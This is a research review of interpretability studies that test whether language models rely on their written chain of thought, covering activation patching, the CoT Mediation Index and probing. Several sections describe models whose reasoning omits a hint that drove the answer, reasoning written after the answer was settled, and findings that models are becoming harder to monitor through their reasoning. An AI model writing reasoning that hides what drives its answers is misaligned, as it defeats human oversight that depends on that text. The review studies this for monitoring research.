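Sathyanarayanan and colleagues combine removal with a control patch in their CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without it. At one layer, they copy states from the run without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other run, matching them by token number. The CoT drop is the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, or zero if the log-probability rises:

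Δ_CoT = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after the patch))

Any patch may disturb the model, so they repeat the procedure at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. They average the fall over several draws, eight by default, to get the control drop, Δ_control. The index at that layer is

CMI = max(0, Δ_CoT − Δ_control) / max(Δ_CoT + Δ_control, 0.001)

except that they set it to zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001. This floor stops numerical noise from counting as an effect, and the 0.001 in the denominator keeps very small drops from producing a large ratio. The index runs from 0 to 1, and they define bypass as 1 − CMI.

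Suppose the CoT drop is 1.2 and the control drop is 0.4. The patch at the reasoning positions then divides the answer's probability by about 3.3, and the control patch divides it by about 1.5. The index is (1.2 − 0.4) / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.5.

Now suppose both drops are 2.0. Each patch divides the answer's probability by more than 7, so the states at the reasoning tokens clearly matter. But the index is 0 / 4 = 0, and the bypass score is 1. An index of zero means that the reasoning positions mattered no more than the control positions, so the model may still have relied heavily on the reasoning.

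The index can also be too high. If the CoT drop is 0.002 and the control drop is zero, the index is 1, even though the answer has lost only 0.2% of its probability. Readers therefore need both drops as well as the index.

The control patch is also a weaker check than it seems. Both prompts begin with the same question, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the states at the question tokens are identical in the two runs and swapping them changes nothing. Only control positions after the question can reveal general damage from patching, and a random draw may include few of them.

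Matching by token number has another problem. In the prompt without reasoning, the words "Final answer:" and the reference answer come straight after the question, so patching by number can put states from those words, including the answer, into the reasoning positions from which the experiment is supposed to remove information.

### Scores on three sets of questions

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues applied the index to eleven models on the first 20 questions in their StrategyQA file. They plotted the results as heatmaps, with a row for each question and a column for each layer. The table gives the average score over all layers and questions, and the share of each question's layers that scored above zero, averaged over questions.

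| Model | Mean CMI | Layers above zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 5.14 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66 |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 1.25 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00 |

The table leaves out Qwen3-0.6B because its published row is identical to phi-2's, including which layers were active. Both rows list 32 layers, but Qwen3-0.6B has 28, so its row is probably a copying error.

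Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that size alone does not make a model depend more on its reasoning. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but scores far lower, which they attribute to the smaller model's training on reasoning. They also suggest that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through some of its specialized sub-networks, may use reasoning at more layers. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but one pair of models and one mixture-of-experts model aren't enough to establish them.

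Some of the averages depend on very few positive scores. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so 20 questions give 720 scores, and 0.14% of 720 is one. Its mean of 0.0014 also implies that the scores sum to about 1. The entire result for this model thus appears to come from one layer on one question, where the index was close to its maximum. Qwen3-4B scored exactly zero in all 720 cases. Even if the model ignored its reasoning, one would expect the CoT drop to exceed the control drop occasionally by chance, so the lack of any positive scores could mean that the patches were not working as intended.

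The models also didn't write the reasoning in these tests. For StrategyQA, the prompt supplied facts, smaller questions and evidence from the dataset. The scores measure how models process helpful text that someone else prepared, which may differ from how they process their own reasoning.

This matters most for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested ten questions, each with a true answer and a popular false one. Of the 20 scores, 17 were zero and the highest was 0.0092. They describe this as near-total bypass. But the prompt that was supposed to include reasoning contained only the question, the sentence "Let's think step by step." and the answer, so the model had no written reasoning to bypass.

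On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were much higher. They averaged about 0.37, ranging from zero on five of the 20 problems to 0.868, and tended to be higher on problems that needed more arithmetic steps. This fits the idea that models depend on written steps when they can't do the work without writing it out. But the scores come from only one model, DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot that can't solve such problems. From the question alone, it gave the correct answer a probability below 1% on every problem. The supplied solutions usually end by stating the final number, so the model could have benefited just by copying it.

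### When a late layer scores zero

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a CoT drop of zero at a late layer doesn't prove bypass, because a model can copy information out of the reasoning before the patched layer. For example, if the answer position reads the number 12 from the reasoning at layer 10 and doesn't need to read it again, a patch at layer 20 gives a CoT drop of zero. This zero shows only that the answer needed nothing more from the reasoning positions after layer 20.

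Replacing the keys and values at the reasoning positions at every layer would close this gap, because the answer position could never attend to the originals. But the experiment would no longer show at which layer the information moved.

Positive scores at the last layer are harder to explain. If the layer numbers start at 0, as they seem to, five models in the table have them. A patch to a reasoning state after the last layer cannot affect the answer, so the replaced positions probably included one from which the model produced the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues mention that when their code can't find the reasoning in a prompt, it patches the last few tokens instead. This fallback would produce such scores, and it casts some doubt on their finding that certain models use reasoning mainly in their late layers.

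### Holding the response fixed

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied a user's suggestion that models rarely mention. They used Scruples, a collection of real-life moral conflicts with verdicts from an online community, and had two models judge whether the person describing each conflict was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user said they thought the person was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Among 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checking found that 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion.

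To see how the suggestion affected the model, they placed the same response after both prompts and compared the model's probabilities for each next token. Since only the prompt differed, any difference in the probabilities had to come from it. They measured this difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

The responses had many tokens, so the researchers first trained a small network to find promising positions. It adjusted the hidden states at a middle layer to make the model's output under one prompt resemble its output under the other. The researchers then estimated how much each adjustment had helped. The most helpful adjustments tended to be at the question at the end of the prompt ("Is the author in the wrong?") and at line breaks, indents and punctuation in the response.

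Finally, they patched the original models at those positions, without the small network. Patching the question and the filler tokens together recovered 16.2% of the suggestion's effect for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, where 100% would mean the KL divergence fell to zero. Patching only the filler recovered 11.4% for Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3% for DeepSeek. Across these tests, patching the chosen tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

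This result is better evidence than a low CMI that a model's hidden states can carry something its reasoning text leaves out. The experiment compares identical words, and the random patches show that the chosen positions matter more than most. But more than 80% of the effect remained unexplained, and some of the recovered part came from the question, which the model reads before it starts to reason. The figures also cover the whole response, so they don't show how much of the effect on the final verdict was recovered.

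### Comparing the states behind an answer and its explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use patching to measure whether the same hidden states influence a model's answer and its explanation. In their setup, the answer cannot depend on the explanation because the model answers first.

They begin with a question and change a few words so that a different answer becomes correct. Then they restore one hidden state at a time from the original run. The effect of each state is

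P(output with the state restored) − P(output without it)

where the output is either the original answer or the original explanation. Repeating this for every layer and for every position from the first changed word onwards gives two maps. They average over the tokens of each output and calculate the cosine similarity of the maps, which compares their patterns and ignores their overall size. A score of 1 means that the patterns match, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated.

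They tested Gemma 2 models of three sizes on everyday reasoning (CoS-E), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and recognizing statements that contradict common sense (ComVE). Each cell gives the base model's score, then that of the version trained to follow instructions.

| Task | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.39 | 0.34, 0.37 |
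| e-SNLI | 0.08, 0.11 | 0.26, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.39 |
| ComVE | −0.06, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.51 |

The instruction-trained version scored higher in all nine pairs, which Yeo and colleagues take as evidence that such training makes explanations more faithful. Comparing the maps can reveal a problem that tests of dependence miss, since an explanation built from entirely different states than the answer would be suspect. But an answer and an explanation can draw on the same states while the explanation misdescribes what the model did with them. Similar maps are also likely when an explanation repeats the answer and the key words of the question. Part of the difference in scores may also come from the prompts, which included three worked examples for the basic models and none for the instruction-trained ones.

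Yeo and colleagues corrupt the question by replacing words, a method that is useful more generally. An older technique adds random noise to the vectors of important words. When they tried this on ComVE, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, as though it no longer understood the task. Replacing the words made it switch to the other answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends replacing words, citing tentative evidence that some other forms of corruption make models behave abnormally. However, the replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original.

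### Unnatural states

Even with natural text, a patch can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a model's natural states are the points within a distance of 1 from the centre, which include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

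Replacing a whole state avoids this problem at the patched position, because the new vector comes from a real run. The combination of states across positions can still be unnatural. In Ann's patched run, the question's states describe a 20-dollar note, while the reasoning's states may describe a 50-dollar one.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A pernicious departure might produce the answer the experimenter predicted, and so seem to confirm a false account of the model.

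It is difficult to tell whether a successful intervention worked through the model's usual mechanism or through a pathway that is normally inactive. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test but could respond to unusual states, so Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions depended on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying these misleading interventions, which tended to be closer to natural states than the others.

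Liu and Chen did better with a test that limited neurons downstream of the patch to the range of values seen in normal runs, then checked whether the intervention still worked. The test was unreliable when a hidden pathway kept every neuron within its normal range but produced an unusual combination of values.

The results for ordinary models are somewhat reassuring. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carried the real signal and then used an optimizer to search for an effective replacement. Copying a state from another run involves no such search. But these tests used short sentences, and replacing dozens of reasoning states at once is a larger disturbance.

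### Backups and interactions

Other components can compensate for a state that the experimenter has removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost effect. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 2 to the right answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. A chain of thought often repeats the same number or conclusion at several positions, which gives the model many ways to compensate. Patching one position may therefore have little effect even if the model uses all of them.

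*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the indirect effect measured by patching also includes interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original state and its replacement, and are negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between the two. Ann's runs differ in one number, so their states may be fairly close together. The distance is likely to be much larger when an experimenter replaces a reasoning token's state with an unrelated token's, as can happen in calculating the CMI.

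*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one component at a time cannot, in general, show whether its effect would stay the same if something changed elsewhere. It proposes testing the missing combinations as well. For two groups of reasoning states, this means running the model with neither group patched, with each patched alone, and with both patched, much like pairing each of two questions with each of two pieces of reasoning.

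### Cost

Patching each token and layer separately takes 18,000 runs per question for a 500-token chain in a 36-layer model. The CMI needs fewer because it patches all the reasoning positions together, but its nine patches per layer, eight of them controls, still take 324 runs.

Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per reasoning token to test every attention head in their half-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token chain would take more than an hour and a half on their hardware. This helps explain why the studies use so few questions and such small models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) saves time by patching only three late layers. Attribution patching is faster because it approximates the effects of many patches without running each one, and researchers can confirm its most promising results with real patches.

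## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

If a model works out its answer while reading the question and will give that answer whatever it writes next, the reasoning has no indirect effect to measure. A large indirect effect is possible only if the answer is not fully settled when the reasoning begins.

An answer can be predictable without being fixed in this sense. A model may lean towards option B after reading a question, write an argument for B and then take its answer from that argument. Someone who detected the leaning could predict the answer before the model wrote anything, but replacing the argument with one for option C might still change the answer. To distinguish predictable answers from fixed ones, researchers look for the point at which the answer becomes readable in the hidden states, then patch those states to see whether the model uses them.

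### Reading an answer from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts information from hidden states. To find out when a model reaches its answer, researchers run it on thousands of questions, save the hidden state at one position and layer, and train a probe to predict the answer from that state. They repeat this at other positions. If the probes do no better than guessing at the end of the question but succeed halfway through the reasoning, the model probably reached its answer between those two points.

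The simplest probes are linear. They score each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so they can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. A probe can also detect information that the model stores but doesn't use.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option, such as a remark that an expert had chosen it. They kept only the responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint, and trained probes to identify the hinted option from the hidden state at the last reasoning token. For Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the probes were right more than 86% of the time, when guessing would have given 20% or 25%. Accuracy was also high on questions where the model had not followed the hint, so the hidden states contained the hinted option even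 when it did not decide the answer.

### Arithmetic in several steps

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026; first version 2024) is the most detailed study of when models reach their answers. It used short problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", in which every value is a single digit. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to lay out its reasoning. For the problem above, the model would copy both equations, write "B=5", return to the equation for A, substitute 5 to get "A=1+5", and finish with "A=6".

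Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 new ones that contained none of the same sums. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives the highest accuracy any probe reached before the reasoning began and the highest during it.

| Level | Example | Value asked for: before, during (%) | Other values: before, during (%) |
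|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A=1+B, B=2; A=? | 35.8, 100 | B: 100, 100 |
| 2 | A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | 21.6, 94.7 | A: 49.2, 100 |
| 3 | A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | 17.9, 97.4 | B: 50.5, 100 |
| 4 | A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | 17.2, 100 | B: 47.7, 100; C: 43.7, 23.7 |
| 5 | A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | 18.1, 100 | B: 22.6, 100; C: 50.6, 100 |

They then tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on level 3. Before the reasoning began, the probes predicted the final value with 17.8% to 26.0% accuracy. Accuracy was exactly 17.8% for five of the models, which is probably what a probe scores by always guessing the most common digit. The probes therefore found little or no trace of the final answer at that point.

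The intermediate value, B, could be partly decoded by then. The best probe decoded it correctly 50.5% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in the 32-billion-parameter version. The models may start computing the easy sum while processing the question. But some of this accuracy could come from the probe, since the states also encode the 2 and the 3, and a linear classifier can learn to add them approximately.

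High probe scores during the reasoning are easy to get, because the model writes down every value it needs. At the 5 in "B=5", a probe only has to recognize the token. The timing of the increases is more informative. Accuracy rose a few tokens before the model wrote each value, and accuracy on the final answer to level 3 problems passed 90% only in the last equation.

The same caution applies to C in level 4, which doesn't affect the answer. Probes never found its value reliably, and Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model avoids unnecessary computation by not calculating it. But before the reasoning, probes could read C almost as well as B. The clear difference appeared only during the reasoning, when the model wrote out B's value and not C's.

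Kudo and colleagues chose these problems because they seemed to need written steps, so the results are weak evidence about questions that a model can answer at once. Even for these problems, written steps were not always necessary. When the worked examples gave only the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of problems like those in level 3. In that setting, the best probe accuracy for the final value before the model began its output was 40.8%, compared with 17.9% when the examples included full reasoning. The model seems to have started the calculation earlier when it was expected to answer immediately, so the timing depends on the expected format as well as on the problem.

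### Patching one equation at a time

To find out which states the model used, Kudo and colleagues took pairs of level 3 problems with different answers and copied hidden states from one run into the other. Each patch covered a block of four layers at one equation, in either the question or the reasoning. The text in the patched run stayed the same, and the model generated only the next value. A patch succeeded if the model produced the correct value for the other problem. They tested 2,000 problems and plotted the success rates as heatmaps.

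In Qwen2.5-7B, patches to the reasoning could change the final answer, while patches to the question had little effect. A patch worked only if it covered the equation the model was writing or the most recent earlier equation that stated what the model needed. For example, patching "B=2+3" in the reasoning changed the value the model wrote in "B=5". Patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. Probes could partly read B's value there, but the model apparently didn't use it.

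The same pattern suggests that the model looks up earlier results instead of recalculating them. When it was about to write the 5 in "A=1+5", patching "B=5" changed the number, but patching "B=2+3" did not. Results for the other models were broadly similar, although in most non-Qwen models the question's states weakly influenced the value of B.

These patches address one ambiguity of a low direct effect, which is whether the question served as a backup for the reasoning. If it had, the model would have kept its original answer when only the reasoning states changed. Instead, the model often switched to the other problem's answer, so the question was not an effective backup.

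The patches do not separate the written text from the hidden states, because these runs, unlike Ann's two, contained different words. A patch might replace the states for "B=5" with states for "B=6", which also encode a different written number. The experiment shows that the answer depends on what is at the reasoning positions, but a model that reread its own numbers would give the same result.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the model's computation. That is a reasonable reading for these problems, since the steps the probes detected came in the same order as the steps in the text, but the worked examples dictated that order. They also set aside whether the model's state before the reasoning determines what it writes, which matters more when a model is free to choose its argument.

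### The attention heads that carry the reasoning

Attention heads have to bring whatever the reasoning states contain to the position of the answer. Dura and colleagues copied head outputs from reasoning tokens into a run without reasoning, and also examined which heads had the most effect. They grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and selected the three most effective heads for each group.

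About 70–76% of the selected heads were in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and only 2–5% were in the early layers. Layer 14 appeared most often, and its head 10 recurred across several versions of the experiment. Over the 32 problems, each version that used real reasoning selected between 89 and 99 different heads. When the researchers instead selected heads by their response to random vectors, they got 175 to 186 different heads.

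They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while the model reasoned. In the most damaging case, accuracy fell from 65.6% to zero. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy to 37.5%, so the selected heads matter more than most, but this model is also fragile.

Silencing the same heads also lowered accuracy from 31.3% to 12.5% when the model answered without reasoning, and from 34.4% to 9.4% on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =". When the model did write reasoning, some failures occurred because it lost the phrase that introduces its answer or mixed in material from the worked example, not because it got the arithmetic wrong. The experiment roughly traces the route from the reasoning to the answer through many heads in the middle of the network. It can't show whether those heads carry results that the model worked out while writing or results it already had.

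### Settling early and continuing to write

On easier questions, models often reach an answer long before they finish reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

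- **Probe:** a classifier drew on the hidden states at every position so far and learned which to weight most. (Linear probes on single states did little better than chance.)
- **Forced answer:** they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- **Text monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning and judged whether it had settled on an option.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose, with a difference of zero meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

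Reasoning has been called "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked which of four options gave the meaning of the term "New World Order". A probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times.

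Much of this extra text made little difference to accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

The model can still change its answer after the probe becomes confident. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on the older Python 2 reached 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the model and the probe switched answers. In 215 (41%) of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. The model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realization about half as often per step in those responses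 as in the rest, so its written second thoughts often reflect real uncertainty.

If a model gives the same answer when forced to respond with its reasoning cut off, it didn't need the missing text. But it might still have followed that text if the text had supported a different answer. Testing this requires replacing the reasoning, or its hidden states, with material that supports a different answer.

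Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for early commitment to a wrong or unsupported answer. They labelled a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option but had picked a different one without the hint. Probes on the model's hidden state just before the first reasoning token distinguished these cases from the rest with an AUC of 65–82%. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so 50% is chance level. The early probes also did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the whole chain of thought, on the narrower task of deciding whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint.

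Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the hinted option may become the model's answer early, and that the model then writes a justification for it. This would explain their results, but so would a probe that detects uncertainty. A hint is more likely to change the answer when the model is uncertain, and the probe could detect that uncertainty before any answer is fixed. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on cause the behaviour.

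In one of their tests with Qwen-3-8B, a probe could identify the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end, but its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle. If the model had carried its decision through the whole text, one might expect the probe to work in the middle too. Perhaps the model instead used the hint again just before answering, which was possible because the hint was still in the prompt.

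### The argument that reasoning is latent

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default study a model's changing hidden states rather than its written text. Wang distinguishes three possible reasons a chain of thought helps: the content of the text, the hidden states that carry intermediate results, and the extra computation that comes with more tokens. Most experiments change all three together, so their results fit more than one explanation.

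Wang tried to separate them experimentally. For each task, Wang identified hidden states that seemed to carry the intermediate results, then removed them in some runs and restored them in others. A further test compared runs where the text was corrupt but the chosen states were intact with runs where the text was intact but those states were missing.

| Task | Early readability (AUC) | Removing the states | Restoring the states | Advantage of keeping the states over keeping the text |
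|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems, free reasoning | 0.72 | −9.4 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (school maths) | 0.70 | −8.6 | +6.3 | +4.9 |
| Generated problems, written steps built into the task | 0.67 | −4.7 | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| HotpotQA, written search plan required | 0.66 | −5.0 | +2.7 | −1.9 |

The effects of removing and restoring states are measured relative to a sham intervention of the same kind. On school maths, keeping the states preserved more of the model's performance than keeping the text did. On HotpotQA, keeping the text preserved more. There the model had to find facts in several documents, and the setup made its written search plan part of the task. On harder maths problems, using more computation for search or repeated attempts beat interventions on either the text or the states by 3.4 percentage points. Wang therefore presents the latent view as a working assumption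 for ordinary tasks rather than a universal rule.

Comparing the two kinds of damage is a good way to test one mediator against the other, but the differences are only a few points, and they don't show that the answer was fixed in advance. An AUC of about 0.7 is well short of perfect prediction, and a latent computation can unfold while the model writes. Kudo and colleagues' probes seem to have detected such a computation, with each result appearing in the hidden states shortly before it appeared in the text. Wang's claim that the hidden states do the reasoning could be true even if they need the written steps to do it.

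### Difficulty, ability and better pretraining

Most of the disagreement between these studies can be explained by how hard the task is for the model. If the answer is a fact the model has learned, the model can often retrieve it by the end of the question, and the reasoning adds little. If the answer takes more dependent steps than the model can do without writing, it computes later values only after it has written earlier ones. Kudo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kyle Cox that found both patterns. Probes on the prompt could predict a model's answers to questions about sports, but did poorly on a logical deduction task.

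Text edits show the same pattern. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed the answer far more often on algebra problems than on school science questions, and errors planted in the reasoning do more damage on tasks where the model needs the reasoning. Some models' very low CoT Mediation Index on StrategyQA may have a similar cause, since many of the benchmark's questions depend on general knowledge.

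How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) with smaller models derived from it on the same MMLU-Redux questions. The probe for the largest model was accurate almost immediately, while the probe for the smallest (1.5 billion) began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Size is only a rough guide, though. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and in Kudo and colleagues' level 3 problems, the intermediate value was about as readable in advance in a Yi model with 9 billion parameters as in one with 34 billion.

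The range of tasks that models can do without writing is growing. Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity. A base model has been pretrained to predict text but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so models tend to get better at reasoning without written steps as they improve in general.

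The OpenAI researchers expect this to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their chains of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. They describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that perplexity and reasoning without text are strongly correlated, and calls on all leading AI companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

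Some architectural changes have the same effect. According to a news report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down, and each extra pass raises that limit.

A model that can solve a problem without writing any reasoning may still use its written steps when it has them. Qwen2.5-7B could answer more than three-quarters of the two-step arithmetic problems without writing the steps, but when it did write them, patching them changed its answer. Testing a model without a chain of thought therefore shows where it could bypass its written reasoning, but finding out whether it does requires intervening on that reasoning.

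## Moving reasoning states into a run without written reasoning

An experimenter can test whether a reasoning state is sufficient to produce the right answer by taking the hidden state from a run in which the model reasoned, inserting it into a run in which the model must answer immediately, and checking whether the right answer appears. Removing reasoning states tests whether the model needed them.

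The second run still contains the question, so the inserted state only has to supply what the model lacked. That could be the answer, an intermediate result, or just a signal that makes the model start working through the problem.

### Copying one state at a time

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas applied this test to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and another, the direct prompt, asked for only the final number. They saved the hidden states at every reasoning token in about half of the layers. Then they replaced the state at the last token of the direct prompt with each saved state from the same layer, one at a time. After each patch, the model could write freely for up to 400 tokens.

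| | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Problems for which at least one patch gave the right answer | 99.5 | 99.7 |

The last row includes almost all the problems that the models got wrong with written reasoning. For Llama, only six problems had no successful patch. The researchers conclude that the hidden states often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written solution goes wrong.

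Individual patches succeeded much less often:

| Source of the state | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| People and things in the problem ("entities") | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
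| Numbers that go into calculations | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The last quarter of the reasoning and the results of calculations are both poor sources for patches, and a verb near the start works better. This is surprising if the patches carry solutions, because the model has done most of its calculating by the last quarter, and the results are the tokens closest to an answer.

### Thousands of attempts per problem

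The figures above 99% count a problem as solved if any patch works. Llama's solutions average about 180 tokens, so with 16 or so layers there are nearly 3,000 patches per problem. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 95% of problems. Real patches aren't independent, but with so many attempts even a weak effect could produce a figure close to 100%. A fairer comparison would sample the same number of answers to each problem from the model without patches.

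The share of successful patches is more informative. For Llama, patches succeeded much more often on problems it had solved in writing. A randomly chosen solved problem had an 82% chance of having a higher share than a randomly chosen failed one. The median share on failed problems was 8.1%. This difference may simply arise because easier problems yield more successes in both patching and writing.

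Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 of Llama's problems and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The right answer still appeared 20.7% of the time. It appeared 67% of the time when the replacement pointed partly in the original direction (a cosine similarity of 0.5). So the direction of the vector matters, but about a fifth of the successes do not depend on it.

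They left out patches that had originally failed, because random vectors might turn some of those into successes by chance. But a baseline needs to include those chance successes. Without them, there is no overall success rate for random vectors to compare with the rates in the table.

The random vectors also can't show what kind of information the real states carry. A state that carried only the instruction "work through this step by step" would lose its effect too if noise replaced it.

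### A solution or a way of working

What Llama wrote after each patch gives a better indication:

| Output after the patch | Right answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Full step-by-step reasoning | 62.5 |
| Equations with little or no prose | 51.8 |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6 |
| The answer alone | 10.8 |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than the 8.7% without a patch. Most of the improvement therefore came from runs in which the model wrote out the calculation. This also helps explain why patches from verbs did well, since they led to full reasoning 30.4% of the time. Patches from the various kinds of number led to a bare answer 69–81% of the time.

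In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. In its original reasoning, Llama took 145% of 200 to be 0.145 × 200 = 29 and answered 229. In the run where it was told to answer directly, Llama instead wrote out a new solution after a patch from the word "find". It calculated that 45% of 200 is 90, so there are 290 pears and 490 fruits. The patch may have contained none of these numbers and only given the model a second attempt.

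The researchers also looked for the single location (a layer and a relative position in the reasoning) that worked for the most problems. With enough room to write, the best location in the first quarter of Llama's reasoning recovered 71% or 80% of problems, depending on the length allowed. No location in the other quarters recovered more than 24%. A state from so early in the reasoning is unlikely to contain the solutions to most of these problems, but it could easily signal that an explanation is under way.

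*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows how simple such a signal can be. It describes vectors trained to improve a model's maths when added to its hidden states. At the last layer, the vector worked mainly by making opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the response with one of these words gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B much of the same benefit, though the effect was smaller for Llama.

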